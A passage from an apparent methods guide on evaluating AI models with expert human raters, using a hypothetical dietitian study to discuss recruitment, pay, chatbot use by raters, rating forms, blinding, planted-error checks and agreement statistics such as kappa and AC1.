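
Experts cost more than other raters, and they also disagree with each other. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, kappa between two experts ranged from 0.11 on one question to 0.84 on another. The twelve doctors in the NYU study agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Domain experts can catch errors that other raters miss, but they also overlook some in their own subject. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists judge a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. When the model described how a microphone array was tested, a scientist noticed that the sequence of tests was wrong, while a model developer noted only that detail was missing. Ten other scientists readily caught incorrect and incomplete answers but missed some subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they worked through a list of 20 error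 types. The study was small and mostly qualitative, so it can't show how many errors the list would catch in general.

The most serious limitation is that experts may not know what users want. In one of the four collections of conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Expert and crowd raters had to predict how far a reply would make that person feel, for instance, understood or accepted. On the six questions where a comparison was possible, the crowd's median agreement with that person was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking support may simply both have rated generously. Even so, the experts' predictions were poor, and the person who received the reply is the best authority on whether it made them feel understood.

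The company should therefore ask dietitians and clients different questions and report the results separately. Suppose F wins 60% of comparisons on accuracy with dietitians but only 40% on clarity with clients. The average of 50% would make F and B look equally good, even though F gives better advice and explains it worse. The company could improve F's explanations by rewriting its instructions. If the figures were reversed, clearer wording would make the problem worse, because clients would find bad advice easier to follow. In a follow-up, Szymanski and colleagues also put their questions to lay raters, whose answers can be compared with those of their dietitians and psychologists.

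Asking clients what an answer says is a better test of its clarity than asking whether they found it clear. For example, after reading the answer about potassium, a client could list the fruits they would now buy, and a dietitian could check the list.

### Recruitment and screening

Crowd platforms let researchers filter workers by their record. Gudibande and colleagues required an approval rating of at least 95%, at least 100 completed tasks and a location in an English-speaking country, and paid about $15 an hour. Hosking and colleagues required native English and a 100% approval rating, and paid a median of over £13 an hour. As an attention check, they also included answers taken from a different prompt, which workers rated lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But workers recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors. Approval ratings and attention checks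 screen out careless people but don't test whether a rater can recognise a wrong answer.

To hire dietitians, the company can advertise through a professional association, a hospital or a recruitment firm. For GDPval, a test of AI on tasks from paid work, OpenAI recruited people with experience in each occupation. Where the profession has a public register, the company should check each applicant's name against it. It should also match raters to questions, as Feng and colleagues did, because a dietitian who has worked only with athletes may be only a near-expert on kidney disease.

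A qualification test can then show whether applicants catch the errors that matter. The company might ask a senior dietitian to write ten answers and plant a mistake in five of them, such as a wrong sodium target or a missed interaction with a medicine. Some of the faulty answers should be confident and well organised, and some of the correct ones hesitant, so that nobody can pass by judging tone. Near-experts who pass may be able to do some of the work, although how well they can replace specialists depends partly on their instructions.

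Pay affects the verdicts as well as the budget. If each of the 600 verdicts takes ten minutes, the 100 hours of work would cost $1,500 at a crowd worker's $15 an hour and $7,500 if a dietitian charges $75. A flat fee per verdict rewards speed, so an hourly rate is safer when raters need to look things up. Wen and colleagues paid story raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The company can do something similar only on planted answers, since it doesn't know the right verdict on the rest.

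Bonuses can also distort what raters report. The programming students earned $9 if they were certain and right, $1 if they were certain and wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A student with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 on average (0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $1) for claiming to be certain, but only $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, so they advise caution in interpreting the confidence ratings.

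Some qualified people should not be raters. Dietitians who wrote the replies used to tune F may recognise their own phrasing and prefer it, and the company's employees have an interest in the result. Researchers who act as their own experts, as in the studies by Hosking, Kumar and Martin-Boyle, know what they are trying to find out. The developer often pays the raters, but they needn't know which of the two models is the developer's. Anyone publishing an evaluation should state who the raters were, who paid them and what ties they had to the developers.

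### How many raters per answer

With only one rater per answer, researchers cannot tell a hard question from a careless rater. They often use three, because a majority can settle most disagreements. Gudibande and colleagues used three raters for each pair of answers, Kumar and colleagues used three experts, and Hosking and colleagues collected four ratings of each answer.

Combining verdicts can make up for a lack of expertise on some tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites 2008 research showing that pooled non-expert judgements matched expert quality on language tasks. This works when each rater is right more often than not. If three raters are each right with probability *p* and err independently, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 90% for *p* = 0.8.

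When most raters miss the same error, the formula shows that adding raters makes the majority less accurate. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted 65% of the wrong answers about stories after the language model was trained with the reward model built for the task, so *p* was only 0.35 for those answers. A majority of three such raters would accept 72% of them. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that averaging crowd ratings did not close the gap with experts, so even ten lay raters can't replace a dietitian for errors that lay people can't see.

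Adding dietitians reduces the effect of their differences of opinion. But having a fourth dietitian rate the same question costs as much as getting a first rating on a new one, and the better use of the money depends on how much the verdicts vary.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The company then pays a dietitian's fee for an automatic judge that it didn't choose and can't check. If the rater uses B, B is judging its own answers.

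Raters who rely on a chatbot may also give worse verdicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. With plain instructions, four models matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average, and accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 87%. Current models would probably do better. But even a more accurate chatbot would undermine the comparison if several raters used it, because their verdicts would agree without being independent.

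Estimates of how many raters do this vary widely:

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Workers who used a language model to summarise research abstracts | 33–46% |
| Prolific, May to July 2025 | Participants whose typing didn't match their written answers | About 9% |
| Researchers, August 2025 to March 2026 | Researchers with crowdsourcing experience who had noticed such use | 44% |
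| Twelve survey companies | Responses with text that a person probably didn't write | Under 1% |
| Mechanical Turk, same study | The same | About 16% |

The first row comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which combined keystroke records with software that classifies text. The task was summarising, which is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the temptation to use one was unusually strong. The second row comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a study of 928 participants. The study flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared their keystrokes with the answer by hand. It found the 9% despite measures to deter cheating. Some of these people may have copied from a source other than a chatbot, and anyone who retyped a chatbot's words would have gone undetected.

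The 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, most often to evaluate a model's output. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed chatbot use. They may be better at spotting it, or may have run more studies. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

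The last two rows come from a study that Prolific funded, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study mainly tested for surveys completed entirely by software, so it is weak evidence about people who consult a chatbot. Its lead author works for Prolific and thinks the 16% on Mechanical Turk came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to take part, noted that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

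All of these figures come from crowd work or surveys, and most concern written text. None measures how often a dietitian or doctor consults a chatbot before choosing the better of two answers. Professionals have a reputation to protect, but they may also use a chatbot at work every day and see no harm in it. The instructions should therefore specify whether raters may use one and for what, for example to look up a guideline but not to ask which answer is better.

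Among the researchers who had noticed chatbot use, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64%. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider none of these universally reliable. Common precautions included warnings, attention checks and blocking copy and paste. However, a warning may give workers the idea of using a chatbot, and they can get around a paste block by using a second device.

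A rater who only clicks a button leaves no writing style to check, but the time they take is still useful evidence. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read, so a verdict after twenty seconds is suspect. Asking raters to type a short reason gives the company some text and keystrokes to examine.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method that needs only the verdicts. The company first has a popular chatbot judge the same pairs, then looks at the questions on which the chatbot made the same choice. Suppose it chose F on 120 of the 200. For these questions, the method gives each rater a score:

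score = (agreement with a colleague on the same question) − (agreement between the rater's verdict on one question and the colleague's verdict on another)

Suppose two honest dietitians each prefer F on two-thirds of the 120 questions and agree with each other on 80% of them. If their verdicts came from different questions, they would match by chance (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time, so each scores 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses F on all 120. Those verdicts match an honest dietitian's 67% of the time, whether they come from the same question or different ones, so the copier scores zero. The full method repeats this for the questions on which the chatbot chose B and combines the results.

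The method assumes that honest raters share information that the chatbot's verdicts don't contain. Zhang and colleagues found support for this assumption in two sets of subjective labels when they tested it with the same model that the simulated cheats used. The method catches people who copy or guess on some of their questions, but it may miss someone who reads both answers and then lets the chatbot sway them. It also needs many verdicts from each rater. Dietitians who honestly disagree a lot would score close to zero too.

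With only three dietitians, the company can use a simpler check by including a few pairs on which the popular chatbots choose the wrong answer and a competent dietitian would not. A rater who agrees with the chatbots on most of these pairs has either copied their choice or missed the same errors. Either way, the company should not rely on that rater's other judgments.

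## Writing the instructions and the rating form

Two dietitians can notice the same strengths and faults in a pair of answers and still choose differently, because one cares most about accuracy and the other about whether the client will understand. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found such differences among five raters who compared AI-written research reports. One rater's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were. Another also cared about relevance but gave much more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. The company can reduce these differences by telling its raters what to value.

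### Instructions for the dietitians

The instructions for comparing F and B could fit on one page:

> 1. The client is an adult with no training in nutrition, who will read the answer at home and may act on it without asking anyone else.
> 2. Put correctness and safety first. If one answer contains a mistake that would change what the client eats or takes, choose the other, even if it is harder to read. If both contain such a mistake, choose the less harmful one. If both are correct, choose the one this client could follow more easily.
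> 3. You may consult the clinical guidelines and food composition tables in the shared folder. Do not ask a chatbot or another rater.
> 4. Most pairs take about ten minutes. Take longer if you need to, and tick the box if you could not finish checking.
> 5. Choose one: A is better, B is better, both are equally good, both are equally bad.
> 6. For each answer, mark yes or no. Is every factual statement correct? Does the answer cover everything the client asked? Is it specific enough?
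> 7. For each answer, mark how much harm could come to a client who followed it: none, minor or serious. Copy the sentence responsible, or write what is missing.
> 8. Give the main reason for your choice in item 5, in one or two sentences.

"Is it specific enough?" is too vague, because each dietitian will have a different idea of "enough". A better version is "For every food the answer tells the client to eat or limit, does it give an amount and how often?" Two dietitians checking this should nearly always agree. The new question is narrower and doesn't check whether the amounts are right, so the form still needs the separate question about correctness.

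Item 1 matters because dietitians read answers with knowledge that clients lack. "Limit potassium to 2 g a day" may be enough for another dietitian, but it gives a client little idea of what to cook. The order of priorities in item 2 depends on how the company will use F. If a dietitian will edit every answer before it goes out, completeness could come before clarity, since an editor can fix clumsy wording more quickly than find missing advice.

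Raters should all consult the same editions of the same sources, because a rater with an old guideline may mark a correct answer as wrong. The ban on chatbots keeps their mistakes out of the verdicts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. According to Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, one of these errors relied on a test result that nobody had given the physicians. The group with the planted errors averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the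 group with unaltered suggestions. The physicians were making diagnoses rather than comparing answers, but a dietitian who asks a chatbot about potassium while rating runs much the same risk.

The ten minutes in item 4 are a guide, because a strict limit would push raters towards judging answers by tone. The tick box lets the company see whether unfinished checks come mostly from one topic or one rater.

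### Overall verdict, criteria and harm

The form asks for both an overall verdict and separate criteria because one can be favorable when the other isn't. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers at a Dutch hospital assessed 292 pairs of discharge letters. The AI's letter scored at least as well as the physician's on completeness in 91.8% of the pairs, on correctness in 98.3% and on conciseness in 97.3%. Yet both reviewers trusted only 85.3% of the AI's letters, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. Someone who saw only the three criteria would have thought the AI's letters were at least as good as the physicians'. Perhaps a few had serious faults that lowered their scores by only a point or two, or perhaps the reviewers cared about something the form didn't list.

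The order of the questions may matter too. A dietitian who has just rated each answer for completeness may give completeness extra weight in the overall verdict. If the verdict comes first, a dietitian who prefers answer A may then rate it generously on everything else. Asking for the verdict first keeps it closer to a natural reaction. The form should let raters change their verdict before they submit, because someone who later finds a dangerous omission may no longer prefer that answer.

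Harm needs its own question because harmful answers can be so rare that they barely move an average quality score. Suppose F wins 55% of comparisons, but the dietitians flag possible serious harm in eight of its 200 answers and only two of B's. The company would want to read those eight before launching F, whatever its win rate. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a trial in which evaluators rated the potential for harm by severity, separately from the overall score. The evaluators found potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of responses from physicians who could use a chatbot and 5.3% from physicians who couldn't.

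One flag should be enough to send an answer to a second dietitian, since a majority vote would discard a danger that only one rater noticed. The copied-out sentence lets the second dietitian check the flag quickly and tell a real error from a misreading. The written reason in item 8 helps catch misreadings in the overall verdict too. If a dietitian chose A "because it gives the right sodium limit" and both answers give the same limit, the company can ask the dietitian to look again.

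### What each response format captures and loses

Item 5 lets raters mark a tie and say whether both answers are good or both are bad. The company could also have used a forced choice, a graded preference, scores or a rubric.

| Format | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | Slight preferences, even when raters feel unsure | Whether the rater saw any difference at all |
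| Choice with ties allowed | Which differences raters think worth reporting | Slight preferences; raters also differ in how readily they call a tie |
| Graded preference ("much better", "slightly better") | The size of the difference | Comparability, since one rater's "slightly" is another's "much" |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | How good each answer is by itself | Small differences, especially when most answers score 4 or 5 |
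| Rubric | Which requirements an answer meets | Anything not on the list, and how serious each omission is |

A forced choice can hide how similar two models are. Suppose a dietitian finds F's answer better on 50 questions and B's better on 30, and sees no difference on the other 120. If the dietitian has to choose and splits the guesses evenly, F wins 110 to 90. With ties allowed, the company can see that the two models usually do equally well and that F leads 50 to 30 where they differ. The company then has to decide how to count the 120 ties in the win rate, a decision that a forced choice avoids.

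Graded preferences are useful when small and large wins have different consequences. If F's wins are mostly slight and its losses mostly large, clients might be better off with B even though F wins more often. Raters need examples of each grade, or a cautious dietitian will rate every preference as slight. The company can merge the grades into a simple preference afterwards.

Each point on a rating scale needs a written description, as in *ClinEdge*. On a completeness scale, a 3 might mean that the answer omits something the client would have to ask about, and a 5 might mean that a dietitian would add nothing. Raters can then compare each answer with the descriptions instead of with the last answer they read.

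A rubric's score depends on how the company adds up the items. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three models on 615 questions from business school cases and turned the instructors' solutions into checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, which counts the share of items an answer meets. The same answers scored 49.6% when an answer passed only if it met every item. The gap between the best and worst models also grew, from 6.8 points to 17.6. A language model did the marking, but the arithmetic would be the same with human raters.

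All-or-nothing scoring is too strict for open questions, where a sound answer may leave something out. Partial credit is too lenient if every item has equal weight, as in the study by Patel and colleagues. An answer about kidney disease could meet nine items out of ten and score 90%, even if the one it missed was "stays within the client's potassium limit". The company could make a few safety items compulsory and give partial credit for the rest.

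### Blinding

Raters should not know which system wrote which answer (this is called blinding), because labels can change people's opinion of identical text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 participants the same medical advice under different labels. Participants thought the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed it came from an AI, even one working with a physician. EMARKETER's *Consumers like messages from physicians, until they find out AI wrote them* describes a similar result among more than 1,400 people, who preferred AI-written messages to physicians' own but were more satisfied when told that a physician had written them, whether or not that was true.

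The stated source of advice can have a small effect on how people rate it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

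Physicians seem to react differently from the public. In the 2023 study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI than from a human radiologist. All the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show how the label affects ratings of incorrect advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

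Experts may still need blinding, because an average effect of zero can hide strong opinions on both sides. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that some survey respondents were inclined to trust AI and others to trust people, whatever the content. These leanings may cancel out in a large study but not among three dietitians. The label studies also compared AI with people, while F and B are both AI. If the dietitians knew that F belonged to the company paying them, they might favour it for different reasons.

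Blinding is easy to set up. The company removes product names, logos, signatures and links to its own website, then labels the answers A and B, with F as A on some questions and B on others. In *Towards Democratization* (2024), heart specialists rated treatment plans on ten aspects of quality without knowing whether a general cardiologist or AMIE, an experimental Google system, had written them.

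Replies still differ in style after the names are removed. The AI messages in EMARKETER's report were longer, more detailed and more empathetic than the physicians', so a regular reader might soon learn to recognise them. F may have picked up phrases from the dietitians' replies used to tune it. However, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes participants who couldn't tell an AI's medical answers from a doctor's.

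The company can check the blinding by asking each dietitian, after the last question, to guess which answer in each of a sample of pairs came from F. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. If they guess right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they guess right more often, the result is harder to interpret, because a dietitian who assumes the company's model gives better answers will often guess right if F is better.

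### Answer order, layout and length

Some raters favour the answer they read first, particularly when they are tired or see little difference. Suppose a dietitian picks the answer on the left in 40 nearly identical pairs. If F is always on the left, it gains 40 wins because of its position. If software puts F on the left for half of those pairs, F and B gain 20 each. The dietitian's habit still adds noise, but it no longer favours either model. The order of the questions should also vary between raters, so that those about kidney disease don't always come at the end of the day.

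Layout is more difficult. Distinctive headings or tables can reveal the model, which is one reason to convert all answers to the same format. Hwang and colleagues did this with reports from six systems, and it may have hurt Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Human raters ranked Elicit fifth, while the automatic judge ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the new format may have departed from Elicit's intended layout. The low human ranking could also have another cause, since a separate group of researchers often found Elicit's claims confusing when they read them one at a time.

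The company should change the formatting of the answers as little as possible. It can use the same typeface, text width and citation style for both models and leave tables, lists and paragraph breaks as they are. A table of low-potassium foods may be the most useful part of an answer, and flattening it into a paragraph would penalise the model that included it. If the company has to make larger changes, it can show 20 pairs of answers in their original layout to other dietitians and see whether the preferences change.

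If the company doesn't limit answer length, the instructions can tell raters to credit extra detail only if the client could use it. Raters may still take length as a sign of thoroughness without noticing. Objective wording can have a similar effect. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* found that it increased people's trust in AI answers.

### An experiment with rankings and criteria

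Hwang and colleagues tested how much an overall preference can reveal about separate criteria. They were checking ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Its automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four criteria:

- **relevance**, the share of paragraphs that address the question;
- **coverage**, the share of necessary points that the report includes;
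- **citation precision**, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to;
- **citation recall**, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The average of the four is the report's overall score. To see whether these scores match human opinion, Hwang and colleagues hired five raters through Upwork for an average of $31 an hour. Four were computer scientists and one was a mathematician with experience of rating computer science. In every task, a rater read three reports on the same question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking of three reports yields three pairwise comparisons. The raters worked in three settings:

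| Setting | Questions | Task | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 computer science questions from the benchmark, assigned at random | Rank the reports by personal preference | 600 |
| Near-expert | 20 benchmark questions, chosen by four of the raters as within or close to their own field | Judge each report on the criteria, then rank | 60 |
| Expert | 25 new questions that the five raters wrote about topics they knew intimately | The same | 75 |

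Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Judging them on the criteria as well took 90 minutes.

In the random setting, two raters ranked every set of reports and agreed on only 55.0% of pairs. That figure treats a tie from one rater and a winner from the other as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but even if all the disagreements were of this kind, half credit would raise it only to 55 + 45/2 = 77.5%. Full credit would give 82.9% if 27.9% of pairs were of this kind and the raters picked opposite winners on the remaining 17.1%. Whichever rule produced the figure, many of the disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

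Agreement also depended on which systems the raters compared. It was 73.1% for pairs from the highest- and lowest-ranked systems and 55.3% for pairs from the top two.

The overall preferences were moderately good evidence for ranking the six systems. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.40 between the raters' and the judge's rankings of the systems, or 0.70 without Elicit, but only 0.25 for individual reports. Errors about single reports partly cancel out across hundreds of reports. But six systems form only 15 pairs, so one misplaced system can change tau a great deal, as Elicit did.

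The preferences were much less informative about separate criteria. The next table shows how often the judge gave the higher score to the report that the human raters favoured, first when the raters ranked reports by preference and then when they judged the criterion itself.

| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same criterion | Experts: preference | Experts: same criterion |
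|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

With three possible outcomes (a win for either report or a tie), random choice would agree about a third of the time if all three were equally common. The judge's coverage scores matched the raters' own views on coverage about 60% of the time. They matched the raters' overall preferences poorly because the raters hadn't based those preferences on coverage. The company therefore has to ask dietitians which model is more complete and which is more accurate, because it can't tell from their overall preferences.

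The wording of a criterion also matters. The raters had chosen which claims to check for citations, so they and the judge often checked different sentences. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They were to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. They agreed with the judge on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. Having everyone check the same sentences probably explains some of the increase in agreement, though the raters and instructions also differed.

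On overall preference, the judge agreed with near-experts 65.0% of the time and with experts on their own questions 57.3% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that automatic judges can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a specialist's assessment. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. With 60 and 75 pairs, chance would often produce a difference of about eight points, and the pairs weren't independent because each set of reports supplied three. The two settings also used different questions, and only the expert setting included the mathematician and replaced Elicit with another system. On relevance, the judge agreed more with the experts than with the near-experts. The broader results are better supported, since the random setting had 600 pairs and five alternative judges gave similar results.

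The longer form roughly doubled the raters' time. If the same happened with the dietitians, the 600 verdicts would take 200 hours instead of 100, and cost $15,000 instead of $7,500 at $75 an hour. A cheaper plan is to use the full form on 60 of the 200 questions, and ask only for the overall verdict, the harm question and a short reason on the rest. If the full form takes 20 minutes and the short one 10, the three dietitians would need 60 hours for the full forms and 70 for the short ones, which would cost $9,750 in total. The 60 questions should cover all the topics, and the company should choose them before anyone sees a verdict.

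### Pilots and calibration

A pilot is a trial run with a few questions that won't count toward the results. Two dietitians might each rate ten pairs while explaining aloud how they understand every item. If one marks an answer incomplete because it doesn't ask about the client's medicines, and the other hadn't thought of that, the instructions need a line about medicines.

The pilot should cover every topic, because a form that works in one field may fail in another. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, two experts scored each note on 11 criteria, across five specialties. Agreement was high on every criterion in general medicine, orthopaedics, and obstetrics and gynaecology, but only moderate on four criteria in paediatrics and six in cardiology. A pilot with only weight-loss questions could likewise miss problems that appear in questions about kidney disease.

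In a calibration session, the raters each judge the same few pairs alone, then compare their verdicts and discuss the differences. They may find that one of them treats a missing portion size as a serious fault and the others don't. The company can then add a rule to the instructions. It should not press the raters to agree on everything, because a confident senior dietitian can talk two colleagues into a wrong verdict, which would raise agreement but make the results worse.

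Raters should also commit to a verdict before they see anyone else's, including a machine's. Patel and colleagues had annotators write their own rubrics and grade the answers before seeing any automated rubric or score. Hwang and colleagues later showed some of their raters 151 passages on whose relevance they had disagreed with the judge, along with the judge's reasoning where available. The raters kept their own view only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they accepted the judge's view or called the matter subjective, and near-experts gave way more often than experts. Some of these changes may have corrected real mistakes. But if the dietitians had seen such reasoning first, the company couldn't have told what they would have thought on their own.

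### Repeated items and planted errors

Once rating begins, the company can test each dietitian's consistency by showing some pairs again a week or two later with the sides swapped. A dietitian who chooses the left-hand answer both times has contradicted their first verdict, and one who does this often is probably choosing by position. Twenty repeats per rater would add 60 verdicts, or ten hours of work on the short form. Twenty is enough to spot a rater who is nearly guessing, but too few to show that one careful dietitian is more consistent than another.

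A consistent rater can still miss the same error twice, so the company also needs answers with known mistakes. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, researchers altered critical medical details at three places in AI-written discharge instructions. For the dietitians, the company could change a sodium target in the opening sentence of one answer, a portion size halfway through another, and a warning about medicines at the end of a third. Varying the position would also show whether raters stop reading carefully towards the end.

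Each altered answer needs the original for comparison, like the unaltered suggestions that half the physicians received in the Pakistani trial. One dietitian sees the altered answer, another sees the original, and they swap roles on the next item. If together they flag possible harm in 16 of 20 altered answers and in two of the 20 originals, they are catching most of the planted errors without flagging everything. If they had also flagged 15 of the originals, the 16 flags would be weak evidence that they had noticed the planted errors.

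Planted errors are often cruder than a model's own. A dietitian may notice a wrong number more easily than sensible-sounding advice that doesn't suit the client, so the detection rate probably overstates how often dietitians would catch F's real mistakes. The company can make the test more realistic by planting errors that F and B made during the pilot.

The company should tell the dietitians at the start that some items are checks, without saying which, and leave those items out of the win rate. It also needs to decide in advance what happens when a rater fails the checks. For example, it could replace the verdicts of any rater who misses more than half of the planted errors with another dietitian's. If it decides after seeing the results, it may be tempted to look harder for faults in the raters who preferred B.

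## Measuring how far raters agree

The company has 600 verdicts, three on each of its 200 questions. Before counting F's wins, it should check how often the dietitians agreed. If they usually chose the same answer, other dietitians with similar training would probably choose it too. If they often split, the company needs to know whether the cause was careless rating, unclear questions or a difference of professional opinion. High agreement doesn't make the verdicts right, because three dietitians who learned from the same outdated guideline can all make the same mistake.

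### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two dietitians, who never declare a tie, compare 100 pairs of answers from evenly matched models, then 100 pairs in which model F is much stronger.

| Verdicts | Evenly matched models | F much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose F | 42 | 82 |
| First chooses F, second chooses B | 8 | 8 |
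| First chooses B, second chooses F | 8 | 8 |
| Both choose B | 42 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |

Raters who tossed coins would agree on about half of the pairs, so percent agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters' verdicts were independent. With the evenly matched models, each dietitian chose F half of the time. By chance they would both choose F on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68, which means the dietitians' agreement was 68% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

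When F is much stronger, each dietitian chooses it 90% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa does reflect a disagreement. The dietitians agree that F is usually better, but not about which questions it answers worse than the other model. When the first dietitian preferred the other model to F, the second agreed only 2 times out of 10. With the evenly matched models, when the first dietitian chose B, the second agreed 42 times out of 50.

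The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement:

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of verdicts that went to F. When the models are evenly matched, π is 0.5, *p*ₑ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa. When F is stronger, π is 0.9, *p*ₑ is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80.

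The two formulas define chance agreement differently. Cohen's estimate assumes that the raters choose independently, each picking F at their own usual rate. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, argues that raters who agree often are not choosing independently, so the estimate has no clear meaning for them. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that lopsided verdicts are a sign of little guessing.

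That assumption can fail badly. Suppose two dietitians stop reading the answers and each pick F at random nine times out of ten. Out of 100 pairs, they will on average both choose F on 81, both choose B on one, and disagree on 18. Kappa is 0, which is correct because they agree only by chance, but AC1 is 0.78, almost as high as for the dietitians who did read the answers.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report on three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials. Nearly all the trials had assigned treatments to individual patients rather than to whole communities, and on that feature kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be the better choice, but another of their results suggests otherwise. When the evaluators classified the trials' designs, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues suspect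 that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer designs, a problem that the high AC1 does not reveal.

The company should therefore publish the counts along with percent agreement, kappa and AC1. If F is much stronger, the 82 pairs on which both dietitians chose it are good evidence of that. But both judged F worse on only two questions, too few to show what it needs to improve.

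Papers often describe kappa using a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On this scale, the dietitians' agreement is substantial for the evenly matched models and slight for the stronger F, even though the dietitians disagreed on 16 pairs in each case. The bands also don't apply to AC1, which would get a better label than kappa on most lopsided data.

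### More raters and other kinds of verdict

The company has three dietitians, and its form also asks raters to grade harm. The table shows which measures of agreement suit which data. It mostly follows *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

| Measure | Raters | Suitable verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs of raters | Any categories, as a supplement to the other measures |
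| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories, or ordered grades if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number for every item | Unordered categories with no missing verdicts |
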